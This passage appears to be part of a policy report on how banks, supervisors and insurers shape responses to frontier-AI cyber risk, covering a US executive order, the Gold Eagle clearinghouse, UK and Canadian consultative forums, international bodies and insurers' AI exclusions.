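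Trump's revision addressed only some of the opponents' objections. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 makes participation less of a burden for developers and means fewer models would be waiting at once. But the revision did not change the secret threshold or the government's role in choosing partners, which create most of the risk that the scheme will harden into a requirement.

Other critics thought the order was too weak. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told American Banker that AI companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", and urged Congress to make federal review mandatory. Mark Montgomery, who runs the AI company Kyield, called voluntary compliance "theater".

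### How banks, insurers and civil society influenced the order

Financial firms had at least two recorded chances to influence the order before companies saw the draft. On 27 April the Treasury held a roundtable on AI, cybersecurity and risk management. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026), it brought together senior leaders from banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators. The group was broader than the one Bessent and Powell had met three weeks earlier. The Treasury published a summary of the roundtable the same day.

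On 14 May, five days before the draft reached companies, ten trade associations sent the administration a plan with 12 recommendations. The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) gives the text. The signatories included the ICBA for community banks, the Electronic Transactions Association for payment companies, and groups from healthcare, chemicals and software. Neither the ABA nor any insurance trade body signed.

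Parts of the order resemble the associations' requests for voluntary cooperation between developers, government and critical infrastructure to test advanced models, and for more cybersecurity workers. Trump did not adopt their requests for simpler rules on reporting cyber incidents or for a modernised advisory council (CIPAC) in which agencies and infrastructure companies would meet regularly. The council would have mattered most for later decisions, because it would have given banks and other operators a standing place to raise problems.

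The ICBA (2026) welcomed the order on the day it was signed and said the administration had adopted parts of the joint plan. It listed the clearinghouse among the things it had called for, but the word "clearinghouse" does not appear in the letter. The associations may have proposed one in the more detailed actions for each agency, which they mentioned but did not include. The ICBA also said it had raised its priorities in meetings with the administration.

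The best evidence that officials listened to small banks is that the order mentions community banks. The ICBA had been lobbying the Treasury and the White House since April for fair access to security tools. The leaked draft had the same words, so the banks had secured them before the calls and kept them afterwards. Officials may have thought of community banks without being lobbied, since the phrase also covers rural hospitals and local utilities. The benefit is modest. Agencies must "facilitate access" to tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate", but the order does not say who pays.

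Insurers attended the Treasury's roundtable but got no comparable result, and the order does not mention insurance. An insurer could perhaps apply for early access as part of the financial system, but it would have wanted something different, such as regular data on which flaws attackers exploit and which repairs prevent losses. Without that data, insurers will find it hard to reward customers who use the new tools well.

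Civil society had the least visible effect. Bannon's letter was the best-known outside appeal before the signing. Trump signed the order, as the letter's signatories wanted, but ignored their request for mandatory tests. The Alliance for Secure AI could only react after the text was final.

### The framework for covered models

Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified test and design the voluntary framework. Officials showed the framework to AI companies on 4 August, and the companies signed an agreement on 29 September.

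The order directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", which is reasonable because a voluntary scheme fails if developers stay out. It gave banks, insurers and civil society no such role. Officials could still consult these groups, but did not have to show them a draft or answer their comments.

Banks had the strongest case for helping design the framework. It determines how a developer and the government choose trusted partners, and the stated purpose of early access is partly to protect critical infrastructure. A bank's security staff would know how long they need with a model before attackers get something similar, and which suppliers should receive it first, while developers and intelligence officials would have to guess.

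Civil society groups would have raised different questions, perhaps including what else the government could do with a model it had borrowed for testing. The order calls for limits on use and for protection of developers' confidential information and intellectual property. These measures protect the company that lends the model, whereas Stout's concerns about surveillance and lawful content are about the people who use it.

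### Gold Eagle

On 14 July the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had started work under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. A clearinghouse of this kind collects reports of software flaws, checks them and passes them to the people who can repair them. It is also meant to stop several organisations from scanning the same program while other programs go unscanned.

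Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies three groups that the scheme depends on. AI companies, or others using their models, search software for flaws, software companies write the fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, install them. If any group is slow, the flaw stays open and is known to everyone who has seen the report of it.

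K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the new platform gathers AI-generated reports of software flaws and sends selected ones to VINCE, an older platform where whoever finds a flaw and the software company agree on when to disclose it. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, which CISA was already using. The institute is a federally funded research centre, so it must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A bank may be more willing to share its secrets with the institute than with a rival or a commercial contractor.

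The Treasury's lead role was controversial from the start. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the department had in software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually handle. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the choice might reflect Bessent's large role in AI policy. Much Shelist's *The Trump AI Executive Order*, a law firm's guide for financial and AI companies, defends the choice, arguing that the Treasury's closeness to bank regulators makes financial institutions the clearinghouse's "primary constituency". Both views have some merit. The Treasury knows which failures would endanger the financial system, but an electricity company could reasonably question how the department will rank flaws in the power grid.

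The administration credited "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies" with building the system but did not name any. Banks may well have been among them, since Bessent stressed the protection of financial institutions. The administration did not mention insurers in the announcement. Open-source developers and a university institute have a larger role in this work than civil society had in the order itself. However, their role is technical, and they do not represent the public.

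Rob Nichols, who heads the ABA, had welcomed the plan for a clearinghouse in June. In ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity from AI-enabled threats* (2026), Nichols said the clearinghouse's success would depend on whether organisations of all sizes, including community banks, got timely information and usable tools. The launch did not settle whether they would. Mayer Brown lists other open questions, including which operators would see the findings, how long participants would keep them private, and whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw.

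The last question is crucial for community banks, because most of them depend on three suppliers of core software. If a supplier learns of a flaw through Gold Eagle but isn't allowed to tell customers, a small bank will keep using the faulty program without extra precautions. If the supplier tells thousands of customers before a fix exists, one of them may leak the information to an attacker. Banks and suppliers could have helped officials choose a sensible delay before disclosure, perhaps with an earlier warning that describes the precaution without revealing the flaw.

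Banks also share a version of the developers' fear about voluntary schemes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says bank regulators may eventually treat participation, or at least attention to Gold Eagle's findings, as part of sound risk management. An examiner could then criticise a bank for not taking part. Banks have more reason than developers to expect this, because examiners already inspect how fast banks fix flaws.

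### What a bank risks by reporting a flaw

Two days after the launch, Pape reported the lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by sharing flaws with Gold Eagle. For example, a bank might find a flaw in its payment software in March and report it. If the repair takes until June because a supplier has to rewrite the code, and attackers get in during April, the report would prove that the bank knew about the flaw a month before the attack. That evidence would not exist if the bank had never looked for the flaw. Customers could use the report to argue that the bank was negligent, and an examiner could ask why the repair took so long.

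Reporting a fault can create problems for a bank even without an attack. The bank may have promised a supplier to keep faults in its product confidential. If the bank's lawyers helped investigate, sharing their findings could end the legal privilege that keeps those findings out of court. Journalists or competitors could request the report under freedom of information law, or the government could lose it. PYMNTS's *BPI Urges New Safeguards for Sharing Sensitive Financial Data With Regulators* explains that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants tight limits on how regulators handle data about vulnerabilities and security tests because the data could guide attackers.

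The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares cyber threat information in the way the act requires is protected from liability for sharing it and from antitrust claims. The information is exempt from freedom of information requests, and the company keeps its legal privilege. The act also includes protections related to regulatory use, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

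K&L Gates warns that companies should not assume the act covers Gold Eagle. The act protects a company only if it meets certain conditions, and sending a report through a university's platform might not count as sharing it with the federal government. The report might also have to go through a particular federal process before the protections apply. A separate programme for critical infrastructure information offers some protection against disclosure and regulatory use, but only after the government validates the submission.

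Even full protection under the act would probably not excuse a bank that reported a flaw and then did nothing about it for months, because the act covers the sharing of information. That is right, since customers need some remedy against a careless bank. But it is hard to protect a bank that is working on a repair without also protecting one that is not.

The second weakness is that the act keeps expiring. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it through short extensions, with brief gaps between them. When Gold Eagle started, the act was due to expire in less than three months.

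Banks had raised this part of the problem before the launch. In their letter of 14 May, the ICBA and the other associations asked the administration to prioritize renewing the act in its work with Congress. They said only that the act helps companies share information about threats, and did not connect it to a clearinghouse. They do not seem to have pressed the point very hard. ICBA's *Leading American Trade Associations Urge Federal Action to Address AI-Enabled Cyber Risk* (2026), its summary of the letter, lists seven groups of requests and omits the act. Nichols's statement for the ABA in June did not mention legal exposure either.

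Nobody outside the project could have raised the doubt about the university's platform until officials revealed how Gold Eagle would work. Officials could have learned of the doubt in June, with little effort, by showing bank lawyers a draft design. The lawyers could then have asked them to confirm in writing that a report sent through the platform qualifies, or to provide a direct federal route for banks that wanted one.

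The problem has been fixed only temporarily and in part. Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, reported on 8 September that the House of Representatives had approved an extension until 11 December 2026. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State told Alger that an extension was better than a lapse but such short renewals were counterproductive. The extension also does not settle whether reports to Gold Eagle qualify. By the end of July, the administration had published no guidance on the confidentiality of submissions.

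A lasting solution would require Congress to renew the act for several years and state that it covers Gold Eagle. Bank regulators could help sooner by promising not to use a report against a bank that repairs the flaw within a reasonable time. Without such assurances, a cautious lawyer will advise a bank to accept Gold Eagle's findings but share few of its own. The clearinghouse would then learn a lot about widely used software but much less about the old, private systems that only banks can inspect.

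## How central banks and supervisors consult financial firms

Banks can hardly refuse to answer their supervisors, though they may hesitate to send their software flaws to Gold Eagle. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

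Supervision of this kind gives officials facts about one bank at a time. It is a poor way to learn what banks think a policy should contain, because a bank under inspection has reason to give the safest answer. Some central banks therefore also talk to firms in standing forums, separate from inspections. The Bank of England publishes minutes and attendance lists for its forum, the AI Consortium, whereas the US Treasury published nothing about its warning to bank chiefs in April 2026.

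### Who sits on the AI Consortium

The Bank of England runs the Artificial Intelligence Consortium with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets. Anyone could apply to join until 8 November 2024, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium membership call for interest*. In its terms of reference, the Bank asked applicants for a summary of their experience in no more than 500 words and a topic for discussion. Staff then scored the applications on knowledge and experience, understanding of policy and time commitment, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The Bank expected to choose about 30 people.

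The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June list 26 members, six of whom sent apologies. Nine members worked for banks or building societies, two for insurers and three for universities or research institutes. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which sell computing power and AI services to banks, each had a member. No member came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, a consumer group or a trade union.

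Members are supposed to speak for their part of the industry, not for their employer. Two people who worked for Revolut and Schroders at the first meeting in May 2025 later kept their seats as independents, so membership belongs to the individual to some extent. Members who step down cannot automatically hand their seats to colleagues, but a large bank can still keep its place. After the first members from Lloyds and JPMorgan left the list, other people from those banks joined.

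Members meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it. This makes it easier for a bank's risk manager to admit that a system is hard to control. But readers of the minutes can't tell whether a remark about dependence on cloud companies came from a customer or from Amazon. Members must declare conflicts of interest to the chairs, but the published minutes do not mention any declarations.

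### What the minutes record about advanced AI

Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium split into four workshops, which covered dependence on a few AI suppliers, unusual uses of AI, explaining what AI systems do, and how AI could spread problems between firms. As an example of the last topic, members said in the October *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) that if many firms use the same model to help write code, their programs become very similar, and one mistake could then affect all of them.

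According to the Bank of England, members complained in February 2026 that suppliers change their models at short notice. A bank may spend weeks checking a model and then find that the supplier has replaced it. Some members also doubted that an emergency "kill switch" was always safe, because switching off one system might block payments across the financial system.

The June meeting was the first since Anthropic announced Mythos. Members said it showed the need for industries and countries to cooperate on defence. Some feared that AI was developing faster than firms' arrangements for controlling it. One suggestion was to standardise reports of AI incidents so that firms could learn from each other's failures.

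The workshop on contagion produced the most useful idea for supervisors, which was to ask whether the wider financial system can observe, test and contain AI systems, as well as whether each firm can use them safely. Some problems, such as the failure of a shared supplier, would be obvious within minutes. But if the same model made small errors at twenty firms, each firm might see nothing unusual, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared the firms' results.

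The minutes, from two months after the announcement, contain one sentence on what Mythos meant for cybersecurity. The Bank had dealt with the urgent questions in the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which it chairs with the trade body UK Finance. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CMORG discussed the new threat in April and planned a second meeting with more firms in early May. The forum that produced the minutes meets once a quarter, so it is better suited to slower problems, such as what a bank should do when a supplier changes its model.

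### What policy has followed

So far, no UK rule can be traced to the Consortium. It cannot make decisions, and the Bank and the FCA are not obliged to act on what members say. Every set of minutes includes a warning not to treat the discussion as a sign of future policy.

The closest thing to a result is the guidance in the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), which set out examples of good practice and areas for improvement in October 2026. The FCA drew them from its contact with industry, its supervision and its schemes for testing AI. Consortium members may have contributed, but the FCA does not mention them specifically when describing its sources.

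In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They encouraged firms to use automated defences and manage weaknesses at their suppliers, and said they would coordinate with industry through CMORG, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. By then the Consortium's members, like many other people, had been discussing suppliers for a year.

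It may be too early to judge the workshops. The chairs said in June that they would combine the findings in one publication later in the year and use members' feedback to plan a second phase. Under the original terms, the regulators did not expect to publish the workshops' outputs, so the planned publication is a step towards openness.

Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan, who were on the Consortium's first list for the banks Starling and Lloyds respectively, also gained a more direct route to ministers. A Treasury minister appointed them as unpaid AI champions for financial services from January 2026, a role set out in the UK government's *AI Champions*. Their influence would be hard to separate from the Consortium's.

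### Large and small firms

Applying for the Consortium takes little effort, but members do a good deal of unpaid work, most of it between meetings. HSBC can spare a specialist for this more easily than a small bank where one person handles all the technology risk. Seven of the nine banks and building societies on the June list are large institutions. The other two, Allica and Starling, are much younger and smaller.

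In February, members said smaller firms seemed more comfortable relying on outside suppliers and might struggle to build controls and skills fast enough. That is plausible, but most of the people who said it were from bigger firms.

The Bank of England created the still narrower *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* in July 2026. It admits only systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructure companies in groups with a UK headquarters. Members meet the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre to discuss how they use frontier AI for cyber defence. There is a fair argument for keeping the forum small, since its members could do the most damage if they failed and will share more with few competitors present.

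Smaller firms probably need the help more. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, points out in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that some costs of defence are fixed. A small bank needs security software, specialists and staff to deal with regulators, just as a big one does, but has less revenue to pay for them. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can respond together.

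The Bank of England and the FCA review the Consortium's membership for balance, and CMORG invited a wider group to its May meeting. The large-firm forum publishes its general findings. For example, the Bank's article *Frontier AI* discusses how to build the software that controls a frontier model when a bank uses it for defence. The FCA also lets firms try out AI in its testing schemes.

Most of these measures pass information from large firms to small ones but do less to bring small firms' views to officials. A seat for a trade body that represents small banks would help, because its staff could collect complaints from hundreds of members, as the ICBA does for community banks in the United States.

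### Canada's workshops

Canada has used a series of workshops instead of a committee with fixed members. The second Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence, FIFAI II, held four in 2025, on cybersecurity, financial crime, financial stability and consumer protection. The bank supervisor OSFI, the finance ministry, the Bank of Canada and the research body Global Risk Institute hosted the third on 29 October. More than 50 people from financial firms, regulators, universities and business attended.

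OSFI's *FIFAI II* gives the results of a poll in which the hosts asked participants what would most strengthen resilience against failures at outside suppliers. Each participant could choose two answers.

| Measure | Share of participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| Legislation covering AI service providers | 52% |
| Common testing and certification | 44% |
| Stronger disclosure requirements | 33% |
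| Moving AI models to alternative suppliers | 27% |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 4% |

Participants wanted legislation because most AI suppliers operate outside financial regulation, while banks remain responsible for the services they buy. They urged Canada to consider extending regulation to critical suppliers, and mentioned the UK's 2024 regime for critical third parties as a model. They doubted that simply telling banks to use more suppliers would work, because there are few to choose from and switching is hard.

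Banks have an interest in this answer, because a law on suppliers would move some of the burden off them. But regulators and academics also took part, and OSFI did not publish figures for each group. There were a little over 50 participants, so each person accounts for nearly two percentage points.

Only 4% of people polled in Canada chose incident reporting, which is surprising because members of the UK Consortium later wanted more consistent reports. Each person could choose only two measures, so people may have left out reporting because they preferred measures that prevent failures, not because they opposed it. The poll also took place before Mythos, and before developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems.

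The Canadian format has two advantages over the British one. Readers can see how much support each proposal had, which they can't tell from the Consortium's phrase "some members suggested". Canada's finance ministry also helped run the workshop, whereas the UK Treasury only observes the Consortium. But participants in a one-day workshop can't follow up their proposals as the Consortium's groups did over several meetings.

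In both countries, officials also used these conversations to promote AI. Peter Routledge, the head of OSFI, asked the workshop whether firms were "hiding behind incrementalism". The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 on what was stopping regulated firms from adopting AI. It did so partly because it has a legal objective to support growth, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). At a meeting about how to increase the use of AI, a firm may find it harder to say that it thinks a system is too risky to use.

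### What international authorities concluded in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England. On 31 August 2026 the FSB (2026) published a letter from Bailey to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He warned them that the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its effect on cyber risk.

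Bailey wanted financial firms to be able to recover from a serious attack and to make sure their critical suppliers could too. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that this included restoring systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no usable software left on them. Bailey also wanted firms and suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

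Bailey's other request went beyond finance, urging governments to support the safe and responsible release of advanced models as a priority. He noted in the letter that many countries still lacked safeguards on how companies develop and release these models. The FSB itself would look for steps "within its mandate and expertise".

It is unclear which firms, if any, informed the letter. The FSB's members are public authorities, and its announcement does not mention a consultation. Bailey's concern about concentrated suppliers matches what the Consortium had been telling the Bank of England since May 2025. But the FSB had already heard the same concern in May 2024, at a closed roundtable it held in Paris with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD and FSB (2024), firms there wanted contracts that would show them how their suppliers used AI, and participants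 worried that a few companies would dominate the market.

Participants in Paris also thought that existing rules were sufficient for the use of AI in banking and insurance. This view is compatible with the Canadian demand for legislation, which concerned suppliers rather than banks. Both positions would also serve banks' interests.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, examined the cyber risk from frontier AI in a 2026 Bulletin. The Bulletin traces the danger to the long chains of commercial software, open-source code and outside suppliers that banks and payment systems depend on. Better tools for attackers could therefore harm far more than one institution. It considers how public policy could support financial stability, a narrower question than how developers should build or release their models.

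The European Systemic Risk Board concluded in July that there was no fully effective way to reduce the risk, and that any solution would need AI providers, software companies, security firms, open-source developers, banks and authorities to work together. It expected that the time available to repair a flaw before attackers could use it would fall from weeks to hours. It also noted that the rules requiring banks to test changes before installing them could slow their defences.

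The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has said less about its plans. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October that the group intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which participants talk through their response to an imagined crisis. Colliander (2026), in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, describes these as joint tests of how the financial system would cope with AI-driven cyberattacks. The official communiqué was more cautious, stating that ministers and governors had discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk and how to improve their collective preparedness, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted that officials had not set a date for the exercises.

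It is also unclear whether banks will take part. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the ministers, has encouraged cooperation between governments, firms and academics. An exercise with only officials could test whether governments share information quickly, but the officials would have to guess how long banks need to restore their systems.

### What financial firms can contribute

Banks know which suppliers they depend on. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in just over half of the systems that matter most to firms. A bank cannot see its competitors' contracts, but a supervisor can compare contracts across banks. If ten banks bought ten different customer-service tools, the supervisor might discover that eight ran on the same model. Officials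 responsible for AI could then tell which developer's failure would do the most damage to payments.

Firms can also say how long they need to repair and recover, which should affect how developers release models. A month's early access protects a bank only if it can test and install its repairs within that month. A bank whose supplier needs three months would still be exposed when others got the model. Martin cites a scenario in the UK's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on a financial system's hard drives, and restoring it could take years.

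Officials should be wary of the estimates that firms volunteer of their own readiness. In April 2026, within weeks of the Mythos announcement, the Bank of England and UK Finance said in a statement for CMORG that the industry was "prepared for these developments". Exercises and recovery tests give better evidence because they require a bank to show that it can restore a system by a deadline.

Incident records would help officials trace failures to their source. One bank's report that a payment agent sent the wrong amount might look like a local mistake, but five similar reports after the same model update would point to the supplier. Officials could only compare reports if firms recorded incidents in the same way, which is why the Consortium's suggestion of a standard matters. Insurers' loss data could show how much each failure cost.

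Banks also have long experience of checking models. In model validation, people who did not build a model test whether it works and set limits on its use. The Consortium's members applied this approach to generative AI and concluded that firms should test both the underlying model and the rest of the system, including the documents it searches and the instructions it receives. AI policymakers could borrow the ideas of separating builders from checkers and retesting a system after it changes.

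The comparison has limits, because a bank can check a credit model against borrowers who later repaid or defaulted, but no such record exists for most of what a frontier model might do. Members accepted that the unpredictability of generative AI raised new difficulties. They also argued that the Bank's rules on model risk often put generative AI in the highest category, and wanted other factors to count in its favour. Such a change may be sensible, but it would also mean lighter controls for the members' employers.

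Stress tests may transfer better to AI policy. In a stress test, a supervisor describes a severe but plausible event and each bank works out whether it could survive. The same method could show what would happen if a widely used model became unavailable for a week, or if attackers had a tool like Mythos before most banks did. Consortium members recommended war games for this purpose because they doubted that anyone could forecast particular failures.

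Even good evidence from banks may not lead to enough protection. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) argues that private firms have limited incentives to manage cyber risk well. A bank that cuts its security budget keeps the savings, but an attack that starts there may spread to other firms. Banks' advice about what is affordable therefore needs more scrutiny than their advice about how firms are connected.

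### Whether the advice reaches those who regulate developers

Financial supervisors can order a bank to repair its software, test its recovery plan or stop using a supplier, but they mostly cannot tell an AI developer how to test a model or when to release it. The UK's regime for critical third parties is a partial exception, because it sets service and resilience standards for suppliers that the financial system depends on. However, these standards are meant to keep services running, and would not stop a developer from releasing a model that was very good at attacking banks.

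Banks' advice about developers therefore has to reach another part of government. In the United States, Bessent appears to have carried it into the June executive order. This worked because the banks already knew Bessent and he had also become influential in AI policy, which most finance ministers are not.

The British route is less certain. The Treasury, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom have sent observers to the Consortium, and the competition regulator attended at first. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, does not appear on any of the four published attendance lists. Its staff may read the minutes or talk to the Bank privately, but they have not met in this forum with the people who know what a model could break in a bank. The chairs can invite observers at any time, so they could invite the Institute to the next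 meeting.

Canada's finance ministry heard the demand for a law on AI suppliers in person, and Bailey put the case for safeguards on model release to the G20's finance ministers. Both audiences have access to the rest of government, but the ministers responsible for AI would still have to act on the advice. There is no public evidence yet that either has led to a duty on developers. The G7's exercises offer a more direct route, if the organisers invite developers and AI regulators along with the banks. Participants could then ask a developer, in front of the banks that would need the answer, how fast it could cut off an attacker using its model.

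## Insurers and the risks of advanced AI

Insurers can refuse to cover AI developers that behave badly, charge risky customers more, inspect them and lobby for stricter safety rules. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. Since 2025, however, large US insurers have mainly been securing the right to exclude AI from their coverage.

### Leaving AI out of ordinary policies

Most companies carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. Older policies do not mention AI, so insurers have probably been covering AI risks without charging for them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of about twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

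In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most US liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
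- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to Lyons, the broadest form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code, so the definition includes nearly every frontier model. It is less clear when harm arises out of a model. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check a design and the finished part later breaks, the insurer and customer could argue for years about the cause.

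More than 60 property and casualty insurers asked state insurance commissioners to approve AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Commissioners had approved over 80% of the requests from large insurers' subsidiaries by April, a figure CSIS takes from The Information, a technology news site. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

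Approval only gives an insurer the option of excluding AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Jergler in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Some may hold back because customers who use AI everywhere would find a policy that excludes it unattractive. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover more quietly, by revising their basic forms.

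Lam defends the exclusions, arguing that an insurer that can't exclude a risk may refuse the customer altogether. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would prefer AI to stay insurable. But the two views are compatible, because exclusions can protect an insurer from a risk it cannot price and still leave its customers unsure what they have bought.

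An exclusion moves the loss from the insurer to the business that used the model, and to the victims if that business cannot pay, but it does not prevent any harm.

### New policies and how much they cover

A small market for explicit AI cover is growing alongside the exclusions. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, tested an AI tool for screening mortgages and insures its performance. Before offering cover, underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also sell AI cover or help others price it.

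These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a firm whose chatbot gives bad advice, but frontier developers already face much larger claims. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and its insurance did not fully cover that sum (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Before it went public, Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that the losses might be more than any single insurer could pay. A company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every risk, so the warning is better evidence of who would pay for a catastrophe than of how likely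 one is.

A shortage of money is only part of the reason for the gap. The biggest insurance programmes for a single company, such as an airline or a nuclear operator, reach the low tens of billions of dollars and certainly no more than $20 billion, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of $20 billion. Developers' existing policies almost certainly also exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model helped attackers shut down a payment system might therefore have no cover for the largest claims.

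### What insurers have asked of governments

Of the insurers' requests, the one to exclude AI from coverage, made to state commissioners through routine filings, has had the most effect so far. CSIS argues that the commissioners' approvals will probably matter more than most of 2026's AI legislation, because many businesses won't do what they cannot insure. That may overstate the effect, since many firms kept using computers while insurers were excluding cyber losses. But a hospital or bank whose contracts require proof of insurance would have little choice but to avoid activities it cannot insure.

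This channel suits insurers much better than anyone else. Commissioners mainly check that insurers stay solvent and treat customers fairly, and they do not generally decide which risks insurers take on. Nobody in the process is responsible for assessing whether an exclusion makes AI more dangerous. The volume of filings also discourages outsiders. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from an association of insurance agents, cites an analysis of over 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April, including 13,000 in January.

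The insurance industry has had other contact with officials. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that underwriting standards "often act as a form of guardrails". Insurers attended the Treasury's roundtable in April 2026, and two have staff on the Bank of England's AI Consortium. Europe's actuaries answered the consultation on the EU code. None of these contacts has visibly led to a rule on insuring AI.

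CSIS wants the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to convene a federal-state working group before insurers settle on a second generation of exclusions. The association published model guidance on AI in 2023, but it covers only insurers' own use of AI.

### How an insurer can lower risk

Trout uses economic theory and the record of past insurance markets to work out when buying insurance makes harm less likely. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurance had a larger role, though the company did not fund the research.

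The process starts with the price. An insurer estimates how often a customer will cause a loss and how large it will be, then charges a premium to cover the average. A company that might otherwise ignore a disaster ten years away now pays part of its expected cost every year. The insurer can then influence the customer in several ways:

1. It lowers the premium for customers who take more care.
2. It refuses to cover customers who lack basic protections. Many cyber insurers, for example, insist on a second login step besides a password.
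3. It inspects customers or monitors them continuously.
4. It leaves the customer to pay part of each loss.
5. It refuses claims from customers who broke the terms of the policy.
6. It pays for safety research, or lobbies for rules that reduce its losses. US car insurers funded crash tests and campaigned for compulsory airbags.

Some direct evidence supports these methods. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the monitoring started.

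Insurance makes customers less careful, because somebody else pays when things go wrong. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. This can happen only if the customer was taking too little care before being insured.

### A worked example with invented figures

A company may take too little care partly because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year and halves that chance would save society an expected $50 million a year.

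The developer, however, has only $10 billion to lose. A catastrophe would bankrupt it, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $90 billion. The measure would reduce the developer's own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million a year, so the developer does not spend the $20 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it could not pay what a court ordered.

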